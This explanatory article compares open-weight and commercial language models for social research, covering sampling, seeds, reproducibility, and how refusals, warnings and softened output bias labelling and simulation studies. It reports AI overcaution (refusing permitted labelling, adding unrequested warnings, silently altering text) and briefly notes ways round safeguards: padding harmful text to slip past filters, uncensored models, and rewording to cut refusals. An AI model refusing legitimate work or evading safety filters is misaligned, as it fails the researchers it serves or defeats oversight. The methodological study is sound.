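# Open local models versus commercial AI services as research tools: content restrictions, reproducibility and fixed seeds

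## What does a researcher choose between, and what do temperature and seeds control?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models over the internet. Other developers, and sometimes the same companies, publish models that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Researchers in social science and AI safety use both kinds as instruments, much as they have long used survey interviewers and hand coders. Their choice affects what material they can study and whether anyone can check the work later.

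### What researchers use the models for

Labelling text is the simplest research use of a language model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes a case from education research. University students typed a goal for the coming week into a simple chatbot, and the researchers wanted to know how specific each goal was. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0 on their rubric, and a goal that names the Friday tutorial and the five articles the student means to read for it scores 2. Four annotators with doctoral-level expertise agreed closely in a pilot (agreement above 0.85), so the text contains enough information to judge specificity. The researchers use the model to apply the same rubric to far more dialogues than four people could read.

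Models also write text for studies, sometimes in the voice of a person. A prompt might describe a retired teacher in rural Ohio who votes in every election and ask for that person's answer to a survey question. The researcher repeats this for many different people and compares the spread of answers with a real poll. *Out of One, Many* (2022) is an early paper on simulating human samples with a language model. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar call this in-silico sampling in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

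Researchers often rate text for harm with a scoring classifier, which returns a label or a number instead of prose. A team that studies online harassment might run two million comments through one and compare the average toxicity score, from 0 to 1, under videos by women and by men. If the project also uses a language model, the two tools can come from different sources, so the team may have to decide whether to rent each one or run it themselves. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, mentions the French company Mistral's moderation API as a closed tool that developers can use with open models.

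### Three ways to get a model

A closed model stays on its provider's servers, and the researcher's program sends requests and receives answers through an API, the interface through which one program calls another. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a service may add to the language model: a hidden system prompt (instructions that the provider puts in front of the user's text), filters on the output, web search and additional models. A researcher who tests the service tests all of these together and cannot tell which part produced a given answer. After launch, the provider can still update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a developer can do none of these things once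 it has released a model's weights.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to compute its probabilities. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has made available for download. It becomes a local model when a researcher runs it on a laptop, a laboratory server or a university cluster. The file on the disk determines the model's version, and nobody can change that file from outside or take it back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this irreversibility as a safety problem, since a developer cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. For a researcher who needs the same model in five years, it is the main attraction. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) used only four open-weight models because each has a documented version identifier and weights that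 will not change after the study ends.

Many researchers lack the hardware for the largest open-weight models, so they pay a company to run them on its servers. Using a hosted open-weight model is much like using a closed one, but if the host raises its price or drops the model, the researcher can run the same weights with another host or on their own hardware. The host chooses the hardware, the serving software and the numerical precision. Some hosts save memory through quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision. Michaelov and colleagues count such details among the sources of irreproducible results, so a researcher cannot tell from the model's name alone exactly what is running.

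| | Closed model over an API | Hosted open-weight model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | The provider picks, updates and retires it; some providers offer snapshots, dated versions they say they will not change | The developer fixes the weights; the host picks the precision and the software | The researcher keeps the file |
| Settings | Those the provider exposes | Those the host exposes | All of them |
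| Filters | The provider's, often undocumented | The host's, if it adds any | Only those the researcher adds |
| Data under study | Goes to the provider | Goes to the host | Stays on the researcher's machine |

A local model can refuse a task even without a separate filter, because developers also train models to decline certain requests and the effects of that training are stored in the weights.

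The row on data matters most to people who work with interviews or medical records. Stoltz and colleagues use OpenAI's terms as an example. The company does not train on text sent through its API unless the customer opts in, but it keeps deleted prompts for 30 days, and the customer has to trust that the company follows these terms.

### Open weights are not open data

"Open-weight" covers the weights and nothing more. Most of the models that the press and some developers call open source come without their training code or training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Meta's Llama models carry licence restrictions besides. The Open Source Initiative, a body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets a higher bar in its definition of open-source AI. A developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the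 system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. (A description suffices where the developer cannot share the data themselves.)

Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, under a permissive licence, but Stoltz and colleagues found little in the documentation about the training data beyond its scale, trillions of tokens, and its emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. Fully open models are rarer. The best-known family is Pythia, 16 models of different sizes from the non-profit EleutherAI, which trained them all on the same data in the same order and published the code, the data and intermediate stages of training. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and the Swiss Apertus took the same approach. However, EleutherAI no longer offers Pythia's training corpus for download because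 of copyright disputes.

A researcher may need only the weights for a simple labelling task. Access to the training data becomes important when the researcher wants to know why a model behaves as it does, or whether its training data included the test material. A model that has memorised a public set of labelled examples will look more accurate on that set than it is on new text, and nobody can search for the overlap directly without the training corpus.

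### From scores to a word

Whichever way a researcher gets the model, it produces text by the same steps. The units are tokens, words or parts of words, and each model has a fixed stock of them; GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257. From the text so far, the model computes one score for every token in the stock. Scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a second step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities:

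$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over all tokens, and $T$ is the temperature. The formula will be familiar to readers who know logistic regression. Fang and colleagues introduce a language model as logistic regression with a whole vocabulary of possible outcomes instead of two.

The third step is choosing a token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, strictly separates this step from the calculation before it. Software can either take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy choice, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. In both cases, the software adds the token to the text and the model computes new scores.

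Suppose a model is labelling a student's goal and its vocabulary has only three tokens: "specific" with a score of 2, "vague" with a score of 1, and "unclear" with a score of 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities. At temperature 0.5, dividing by $T$ doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1. At temperature 0.1, the scores become 20, 10 and 0, and the first token is about 22,000 times as likely as the second.

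| Temperature | "specific" | "vague" | "unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 0.000000002 |

Temperature changes how often a lower-ranked token is drawn, but never the order of the tokens. A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so programs that accept it usually choose greedily, taking the highest-ranked token each time.

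The best temperature depends on the task. If a thousand goals all had the scores above, a model at temperature 1 would give about 335 of them a label other than "specific", while greedy decoding would give none. This variation is mostly noise in labelling, but in a simulated survey it may be what the researcher wants to study. Repeating the same greedy answer a thousand times shows nothing about how opinion varies among retired teachers, though the variation at a higher temperature may not match that of real teachers either. A low temperature also doesn't make a label correct, since it favours the model's most probable token whether or not that token is right.

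### What a seed fixes

Computers usually get random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed procedure that produces a stream of numbers with no visible pattern. The seed is the number that starts the procedure, and the same seed gives the same stream.

To pick a token, the program lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, "specific" covers 0 to 0.665, "vague" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "unclear" covers the rest. If the random number generator produces 0.70, the label is "vague". Running the program again with the same seed produces 0.70 again, and therefore the same label. At temperature 0.5, "specific" covers 0 to 0.867, so the same draw of 0.70 gives "specific" instead.

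A seed fixes the draws but not the boundaries, which move when the prompt, the model version or the numerical precision changes. Even a small shift can change the label. If the draw had been 0.6650, just below a boundary at 0.6652, a fall of 0.0003 in the probability of "specific" would have changed it. In a longer answer, one changed token alters the text from which the model computes every later score, so the two answers can differ from that point on.

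A seed makes sampling repeatable when the token probabilities stay the same between runs. Hydari and Iqbal explain that two copies of a model that start from the same text compute the same probabilities, and the same seed gives them the same random draw. Both copies therefore choose the same token and have the same text for the next step, and this repeats until the end. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads two copies of GPT-2 on an ordinary processor, gives each its own random number generator started from the same seed, and samples 40 tokens at temperature 0.8. With matching software, the two sequences should be identical. On a commercial server, the probabilities can differ slightly between identical requests, so a seed often fails to reproduce the output. A seed has no effect under greedy choice because the program makes no random draw.

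### Three senses of repeating a study

Exact repeatability means that the same input and settings produce an identical output. Reproduction means that other researchers obtain a study's results from its own data, code and models. Replication means that a new study, with new data or another model, reaches the same conclusion.

Researchers do not use these words consistently. The definitions of reproduction and replication above follow the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The computing society ACM used its two terms the other way round until 2020, when it swapped them to match other fields. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, use "replicability" for what the National Academies call "reproducibility", and reserve "reproducibility" for the same model on new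 data. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses "reproducibility" for how well answers agree when the researchers reword the question. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) points out that a rerun fits neither of ACM's definitions if the company has changed the model since the original study. It is safest to ignore the label and check what the researchers held constant.

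An invented example shows how exact repeatability, reproduction and replication differ. A team has a closed model label 1,000 student goals at temperature 1 and finds that students with specific goals earn higher grades. When the team repeats the labelling, 40 labels change, so the study is not exactly repeatable. The gap in grades barely changes, though, and a second team using the same data, code and model version also finds it, so the reproduction succeeds. A third team collects goals at another university, labels them with a local model and finds no gap. This replication fails, perhaps because the students differ or because the first model mislabelled goals. If the provider then retires the closed model, other teams can still attempt a replication but can't rerun the original labelling.

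Published work also shows that a reanalysis can reach the same conclusion without reproducing the exact numbers. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a language model reanalysed the original data of 180 published studies and produced a usable estimate for 169. Among those, it reached the original conclusion in 80% of cases but recovered the original effect size, to within 0.05 standard deviations, in only 24%. For human reanalysts, who covered a subset of the studies, the figures were 83% and 28%.

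Reproducible labels can also be wrong. Suppose a local model, under greedy decoding, gives the top score to every long goal, however vague. It will return the same labels on every run, and any team with the same files and set-up will reproduce the result exactly. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that a perfectly stable measure can carry a systematic bias into the statistics, so that the estimate is wrong in the same way on every run.

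## What happens when a commercial model refuses to classify harmful text?

When a commercial service declines to judge whether a post is hateful, the researcher's program gets an apology, an error code or half a sentence instead of a label, and the researcher has to decide how to handle the missing label. Dropping the post can bias the study, because models often refuse hateful, violent and sexual text more readily than ordinary text, which concentrates the missing labels in the material under study. If refusals were random, dropping those posts would do little damage.

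### Where a request can stop

Commercial providers first check how customers use their models, watching for breaches of their usage terms. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, describes a "safety identifier" that developers can attach to each of their users to help detect people who may be violating OpenAI's policies. A laboratory that submits 50,000 hateful posts for labelling could appear to be violating them.

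An input filter, a separate classifier that checks the request before it reaches the language model, can also block it. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) gives an example from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which hosts some of OpenAI's models. Azure answered the question "How do I hunt down a human?" with an error code and a note about its content management policy, and the model never processed the question. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) used Azure's filter to grade sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm from safe to high, and whole fields of research deal with those four subjects. The filter can also block medical records. In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, researchers had GPT-4 search 200 emergency department notes for signs that the patient had spent time in prison. Azure blocked three of the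 notes, and the researchers left them out.

Some filters pass a request to another model instead of blocking it. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. That month Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, typed 500 health questions from a public benchmark into the web interface. The classifier diverted 243 of them (48.6%), including 32 of the 36 about cancer. A notice appeared on the screen each time, but a researcher who overlooks it will publish some of Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

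If the request gets past the filter, the model's training can still lead it to refuse in ordinary text or to soften its answer, for example by leaving the slurs out of a summary. Local models do this too. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a court could run on its own machines. Adding a supreme-court setting to French prompts about sexual content raised the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 9% to 56%, while Qwen 3 stayed near zero.

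Finally, a filter can check the output while the model produces it. Adiniaev and colleagues saw 21 answers stop partway with a safety notice.

| Layer | What the researcher sees | What the researcher can set |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms and account checks | The published policy | Nothing |
| Input filter | An error code, a notice or a different model | On some services, whether it blocks |
| The model's training | A refusal in words, a warning or a softened answer | Only the wording of the prompt |
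| Output filter | A missing or broken-off answer | On some services, whether it blocks |

OpenAI's API now has a moderation option with two modes, "score" and "block", which the researcher sets separately for input and output. Judging by the names, "score" rates the text and lets it through, as a study of hateful posts requires. The option controls only this filter and does not change the model's training. OpenAI's responses also have a separate field for refusals, so a program can count some refusals without searching the text for apologies.

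### Why the gaps bias an estimate

Let $p$ be the true share of hateful posts, $r_1$ the share of hateful posts that the model refuses to label, and $r_0$ the share of other posts that it refuses. Suppose the model makes no other errors and the researcher drops the refusals. The hateful posts that remain make up $p(1-r_1)$ of the original sample and the other posts $(1-p)(1-r_0)$, so the estimated share is

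$$p' = \frac{p(1-r_1)}{p(1-r_1) + (1-p)(1-r_0)}$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and a model refuses to classify 30% of the hateful posts ($r_1$) and 2% of the others ($r_0$). It refuses 60 hateful posts and 16 others, and labels the remaining 924 correctly. The estimated share of hateful posts then depends on what the researcher does with the 76 refusals.

| Treatment of the refusals | Posts counted as hateful | Estimate (truth: 20%) |
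|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 140 of 924 | 15.2% |
| Code them as hateful | 216 of 1,000 | 21.6% |
| Code them as harmless | 140 of 1,000 | 14.0% |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of hateful posts to others:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1-r_1}{1-r_0} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a model answers 70% of hateful posts and 98% of other posts, dropping the refusals multiplies the estimated odds that a post is hateful by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. There is no bias if the model refuses both kinds of post at the same rate, even if that rate is high. When hateful posts are rare, the bias can be large even if the overall refusal rate is low. For example, if 1% of posts are hateful and the model refuses half of those and nothing else, its overall refusal rate is only 0.5%, but the estimate falls to about half the true value.

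Refusals can also affect posts about some groups more than others. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite toxic posts politely. The share of posts about nationality was 1.63 times as large among the refusals as in the dataset, while the share about gender and sex was 0.81 times as large. The models therefore refused posts about nationality at about twice the rate of posts about gender and sex.

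Suppose a team collects 1,000 posts about migrants and 1,000 about women, and 20% of each set is hateful. The model refuses to classify 40% of the hateful posts about migrants, 20% of the hateful posts about women, and 2% of the harmless posts in each set. If the team drops the refusals, it finds hate in 13.3% of the remaining posts about migrants and 16.9% of those about women. Women seem to attract more hate, although the true rates are the same. Coding refusals as hateful would give 21.6% for both groups, but only because the model refuses harmless posts equally often in each. If it refused 10% of the harmless posts about migrants, the figure for migrants would rise to 28%.

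Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured this kind of bias using names instead of hateful posts. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race of about 20,000 North Carolina voters whose self-reported race is in the public voter file. Among voters in the four main categories, Haiku labelled only 50.5%, explicitly refused to label 21% and answered "Unknown" for 29%. It left 75% of Black voters without a label but only 18% of Hispanic voters. Based on its labels, the Black share of the sample would be 9.7%, but the true share was 25%.

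Haiku nevertheless appeared to be the most accurate tool in the comparison because it answered the easier cases. It was correct for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, but pyethnicity, a conventional program that labelled everyone, was correct for 90.0% of the voters that both tools labelled.

The missing labels also distorted other results. White voters in the sample averaged 4.3 years older than Black voters, and Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years. Pipal and colleagues traced 4.4 of those years to which voters Haiku labeled. Nearly all of that came from "Unknown" answers, which Haiku gave for older Black voters, so a researcher who counts only explicit refusals would miss most of the problem.

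### How often models refuse

Some of the highest refusal rates are for images. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, gave GPT-4o mini 500 memes from a public collection and asked whether each was hateful. Of the 487 they could process, the model refused to classify 144, or 30%. They coded every refused meme as hateful, assuming that the safety filters respond to hateful content.

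The way refusals are coded greatly affects the paper's results. The results table is headed "Excluding Refusals", but its cells add up to all 487 memes, so it must include the refusals. The collection labels 125 of the memes (26%) as hateful. The model flags 217 (45%) if refusals are coded as hateful, 73 (15%) if they are coded as harmless, and 73 of the remaining 343 (21%) if they are left out. At least 31 of the refusals must have been for memes that the collection labels as harmless, including one with the caption "indians evolution after 15august1947".

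Selvanayagam and Kurti also sent each refused image again without its caption, and the model refused half of these images. They concluded that separate filters for images and text override the model. The test does not establish this, because they did not send the captions alone and a written refusal may come from the model's training instead of a filter.

In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), GPT-5 refused to classify 261 posts that combined a picture and text, 22% of the test set. GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models refused none, so a model's maker and generation do not reliably predict its refusal rate. Human annotators had judged 109 of the refused posts not hateful. All but one of these contained a hateful word or picture in a context that changed its meaning, such as a post condemning a slur. Counting refusals as hateful would therefore have mislabeled these 109 posts, including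 some that condemned hate speech. The study excluded refused posts from its scores, so GPT-5 was scored on a different set of posts from the other models.

Refusal rates also vary widely for text. In Im and colleagues' rewriting task, they ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B on one dataset to 32.5% for Mixtral on another. Seven of the nine models, including Mixtral, were open-weight. These figures include answers that completed the task but added moral advice, so the share of posts with no usable answer was lower.

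Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, counted harmful outputs instead of refusals. They had nine models perform nine ordinary tasks, including translating, summarising and polishing, on 1,357 harmful texts, and checked the outputs with OpenAI's moderation classifier. When translating, the models produced harmful output for 51% of the texts on average. Across all nine tasks, the figure was 36% for GPT-5.2 and 4% for Llama 3.

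An output can count as harmless because the model refused, because it toned the text down, or because the classifier missed the harm, so the share of harmless outputs is not a refusal rate. Toning down is a serious problem for someone who translates a corpus to study it, since a threat translated as a complaint looks like a finished translation. The effect may also differ between kinds of harm. A text with graphic violence led to harmful output in 4.8 of the nine tasks on average, compared with 0.9 for a hateful text.

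Refusals are now rare for many ordinary requests. *HealMed* (2026) put open medical questions to several models in nine languages and collected 3,600 answers from each. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them all. A team should still measure the rate for its own task and prompt. Haiku refused 99% of the names under one of the prompt wordings that Pipal and colleagues tested.

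### Refusals change over time

A pilot test shows only how a service behaves in the week of the test. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages, GPT-5 refused 1.2%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek refused about 2.5%. The figure for GPT-4.1 overstates its sensitivity to content, because about 70% of its refusals cited page length as a reason.

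Refusal rates for single topics moved much more than these averages. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September GPT-5 began to refuse two pages on abortion, which raised that category's refusal rate from 0% to 20%. OpenAI announced neither change. Dai and colleagues suggest that news in those weeks of a possible ceasefire in Gaza and a Texas bill on abortion pills may have played a part, but say they can only speculate. A team that labelled August posts in August and September posts in September could have mistaken such a jump for a change in public debate.

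A commercial model may also accept a text in one run and refuse it in another. GPT-4.1 had repeated the page "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular audits, but it refused 75 times when Dai and colleagues sent the page another 100 times. Over the whole period, it accepted 173 pages on some dates and refused them on others. A single run therefore does not show how often the model refuses such borderline texts.

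Outright refusal may also be giving way to milder forms of caution. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) tested six models with questions about 200 books that people had tried to remove from American schools and libraries, and about 200 similar books with no recorded challenge. Only 30 of the 40,800 answers (0.07%) were refusals, but warnings such as "mature content" were 8 to 15 percentage points more common for the restricted books, depending on the model. Asking for a library catalogue note on why a book had faced challenges widened the difference to 19 points, while asking for the most explicit scenes slightly reversed it.

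Warnings are harder to handle than refusals because they leave no missing answers to count. If a team has a model summarise novels and then measures how alarming the summaries sound, restricted books will score higher partly because of the warnings the model added. Dai and colleagues found a similar problem in answers that appeared to repeat the text but silently replaced or removed parts of it. They left these answers out of their refusal rates.

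### Why providers restrict their models

Providers cannot tell whether a request to translate a bomb-making manual comes from a scholar of terrorism or from someone who wants to build a bomb, and the translation is equally useful to both. Chu and colleagues consider it a failure when models translate harmful text. They cite an international translators' association whose code of ethics requires members to turn down material that could harm the public.

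Some people also try to evade filters. When Chu and colleagues mixed harmful text with longer harmless passages, the detection rates of four safeguards fell by at least 25 percentage points. A provider can respond by making its filter more sensitive, but then it blocks more innocent requests. Anthropic openly accepted this trade-off with Claude Fable 5. Adiniaev and colleagues report that the company set its classifiers to react to some requests it knew were probably benign, with a wider safety margin than at any earlier launch. It estimated that the filter affected fewer than 5% of sessions. That average is compatible with a rate near 50% for health questions, and researchers who work on sensitive subjects will be among those affected.

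There is less reason to refuse to label a hostile text than to translate it, because translating a threat produces a new threat, while the label "hateful" gives nobody anything to misuse. Labelling people is riskier, because a list of voters sorted by presumed race could help someone discriminate. Haiku's behaviour is consistent with this concern. When Pipal and colleagues added each voter's county to the request, the share of voters Haiku labelled fell from 54% to 31%.

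### What a researcher can do

The first step is to save every raw answer with its date and any error code, and to count refusals, "Unknown" answers, errors and cut-off answers separately. Partial refusals are hard to count reliably. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two human coders agreed on 97% of full refusals but only 49% of partial ones.

Studies should report refusal rates separately for hateful and harmless items, which requires a hand-labelled sample. An accurate total is not enough, because errors on the two groups can cancel out. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a model called Zephyr that estimated the share of hateful tweets at 43.0%, exactly the true figure, even though it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the harmless ones.

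Rewording the request may reduce refusals, but every wording that made Haiku refuse less also made its labels less accurate. Im and colleagues cut refusals from 11.8% to 1.1% by translating English posts into Chinese, having the model rewrite them in Chinese, and translating them back. This may be adequate for rewriting posts politely, but in a study of the original wording, both translations would introduce errors.

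A second tool can fill the gaps. When Pipal and colleagues used pyethnicity for the voters Haiku had left out, the error in the age gap fell from 6.0 years to 0.1. But the combined labels were still often wrong and understated the difference in Democratic registration between Black and White voters by about half. A local model might also work. Qwen 2.5 7B labelled 95.6% of the voters and was right about 73.5% of those. In a second test, on the gender of Chinese names, it labelled only 7.6% of the names, about as few as Haiku.

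Researchers who compare models can score them only on the items that every model answered. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study of viewers' emotions, did this after GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked sexual images and Gemini also blocked scenes of gore. This makes the comparison fair but excludes the most extreme images.

Researchers can easily compute bounds on how common hateful posts are. Counting every refused post as harmless gives the lowest possible value, and counting every one as hateful gives the highest, provided the other labels are right. In the example of 1,000 posts, the bounds are 14.0% and 21.6%, and the gap equals the share of posts refused. If the bounds for two groups do not overlap, refusals alone cannot explain the difference between the groups. When half the labels are missing, as with Haiku, the bounds are too wide to be of much use.

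Labelling the refused items by hand is the most dependable remedy, because it requires no assumption about why the model refused. Labelling 76 posts would take a few hours. At the same refusal rate, a corpus of two million comments would leave 152,000 to label, but the team could label a random sample of 500 instead. This would estimate the hateful share of the refusals to within about 4 percentage points, adding only about 0.3 points of uncertainty to the estimate for the whole corpus. However, the coders would be reading a concentrated selection of the worst material in the corpus.

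## Can restricted models write the hostile text that some studies need?

A study that needs new hostile text depends heavily on what a model will write, because a team can label a few hundred refused posts by hand but can rarely write 50,000 hostile ones. Models refuse some of these requests outright. They also often soften the text, which is a harder problem. For example, a character described as a bully comes out as mildly rude, and the study finds less conflict than it should.

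### Studies that need hostile text

Some researchers simulate online communities to test moderation rules before trying them on people, as in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025). Some of the simulated users must be abusive, or there is nothing to moderate. Suppose a rule removes posts above a certain toxicity score. If 100 of every 1,000 posts on the real forum exceed that score but only 20 of every 1,000 in the simulation do, the rule will seem to make little difference, even if it would work well on the real forum.

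Developers of hate-speech detectors need hostile examples for training, and real ones are scarce for many targets. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PersonaHate* that in one widely used collection, the three most common target groups make up 44.4% of the labelled posts and the ten least common make up 2.7%. Cyberbullying data are even harder to collect because the people in the conversations are often children.

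Experiments on persuasion and disinformation need misleading messages to show participants. If the model writing them hedges every false claim, the messages are weaker than real propaganda, and the experiment may underestimate propaganda's effect.

Safety tests also need harmful text. Chu and colleagues had a small uncensored open-weight model, built to comply with any request, write 2,500 texts. They kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged as harmful and gave them to commercial and open models.

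### Villains who lose their temper

In *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), Yi, Jiang and colleagues had leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A second language model gave 1 to 5 penalty points for each departure from the character's description. Average fidelity was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop therefore occurs between flawed but good characters and egoists, before the characters become malicious.

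In one scene, two scheming rulers, Maeve and Erawan, try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while the open-weight GLM-4.6 kept it a tense battle of wits. Softening can leave plenty of crude aggression in the text while removing the deceit, which is the important part for a study of fraud or grooming. A researcher who checks only for insults would miss the change.

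Yi and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to safety training, but their evidence for this cause is weaker than their evidence for the drop itself. They did not compare the models with versions that lacked safety training, and villains may be harder to play. Characters described as loyal also lost about as many points as manipulative ones. The gap between paragons and villains is modest, equal to roughly one extra penalty point per character under the scoring formula. Open weights do not predict how well a model plays villains. The three best villains came from open-weight models, but DeepSeek-V3, also open-weight, came second to last of 18.

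### Bullies who rarely say "you"

*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared generated cyberbullying with 10 WhatsApp group conversations, totalling 2,192 messages, in which teenagers played assigned roles (a victim, bullies and supporters of each side). In one scenario, a shy boy invites his classmates to his ballet performance. GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 each wrote 40 conversations from the same scenarios. The researchers repeated a request whenever a model refused, so the differences below come from what the models wrote and not from missing conversations.

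| Measure | Teenagers | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" and similar pronouns, as a share of bullies' words | 7.5% | 3.6% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| Humour, as a share of bullies' messages | 13.3% | 10.7% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Apology or defence, as a share of messages from the victim's supporters | 24.7% | 71.0% | 99.1% | 80.7% |

GPT-4o's bullies addressed other people directly about half as often as the teenagers did. In all three models' conversations, most messages from the victim's friends defended the victim, compared with a quarter in the teenagers' conversations. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o suppresses harmful content, Grok-2 exaggerates aggression and Llama 3.3 strikes the best balance, although GPT-4o came closer than Llama to the teenagers' mix of insults, threats and other kinds of bullying.

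The comparison has two weak points. The "authentic" conversations come from teenagers acting out a scene, who may be milder or more theatrical than real bullies. A GPT model classified the humour, apologies and defensive messages, and its errors may differ between human and generated text.

### Simulated forums and the missing validation

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated a technology forum on Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit. They used an uncensored open-weight model, Dolphin Mistral 24B, to allow for hostile posts. Their comparison with the real forum was unusually thorough. They ran 30 simulations of 30 days each and compared the results with 30 separate 30-day periods from the forum, using a classifier that rated the toxicity of every post and comment from 0 to 1.

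| Average toxicity | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 0.143 | 0.119 |
| Opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Comments | 0.161 | about 0.20 |

The simulation's opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as the real ones, while its comments were too mild. Averaged together, they make the simulation look only slightly too hostile. A researcher who used it to study how arguments develop in replies would start from the wrong pattern, even though the model was uncensored.

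Much of the hostility also depended on how the researchers described the simulated users. They gave each one a political leaning and a level of toxicity, and set only 5% to "moderately" toxic. In a shorter test, neutral descriptions cut average toxicity by 46.7%. A researcher could therefore adjust the descriptions until average toxicity matched the real forum's, so a match would be weak evidence that the simulated users behave like people.

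Examples in the prompt can also lead a model to write hostile text. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), simulated social media users wrote few toxic replies unless the prompt included past comments by the person being simulated.

Few simulations are checked as carefully as the Voat one. Tomašević and colleagues cite reviews that found most studies rely on whether the output seems believable, and nearly all report a single run. Believability is a poor test for missing hostility because polite discussion is also believable. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that researchers may mistake cooperative dialogue produced by safety training for a finding about society. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), simulated social media users often drift towards consensus, while real platforms stay polarised. *ScioMind* (2026), which describes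 another simulation system, also says in its limitations section that safety training suppresses hate speech and harassment, but adds that it is hard to capture the emotional complexity of real hostility with prompts alone.

Some comparisons with human data are more encouraging. In the moderation simulations, less agreeable users wrote more toxic posts, as real users do, though the correlation was stronger than in the real data (−0.32 against −0.18). Such a check supports the direction of a relationship but is little help in judging how much abuse there should be. The structure of simulated groups can also differ from that of human ones. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network made up entirely of AI users and found that they sorted themselves by toxicity less than people do.

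### Synthetic hate as training data

A detector's training data need not reproduce a whole community, so imperfect text may still be good enough. Two studies reached quite different results.

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, worked on detoxification, the task of rewriting rude text politely. Training a model to do this requires pairs of rude and polite sentences. The researchers used several open-weight models, altered so that they would not refuse, to write the rude sentences. They then trained the same small model on each set of pairs and tested it on sentences written by people. The score combined politeness, preserved meaning and fluency.

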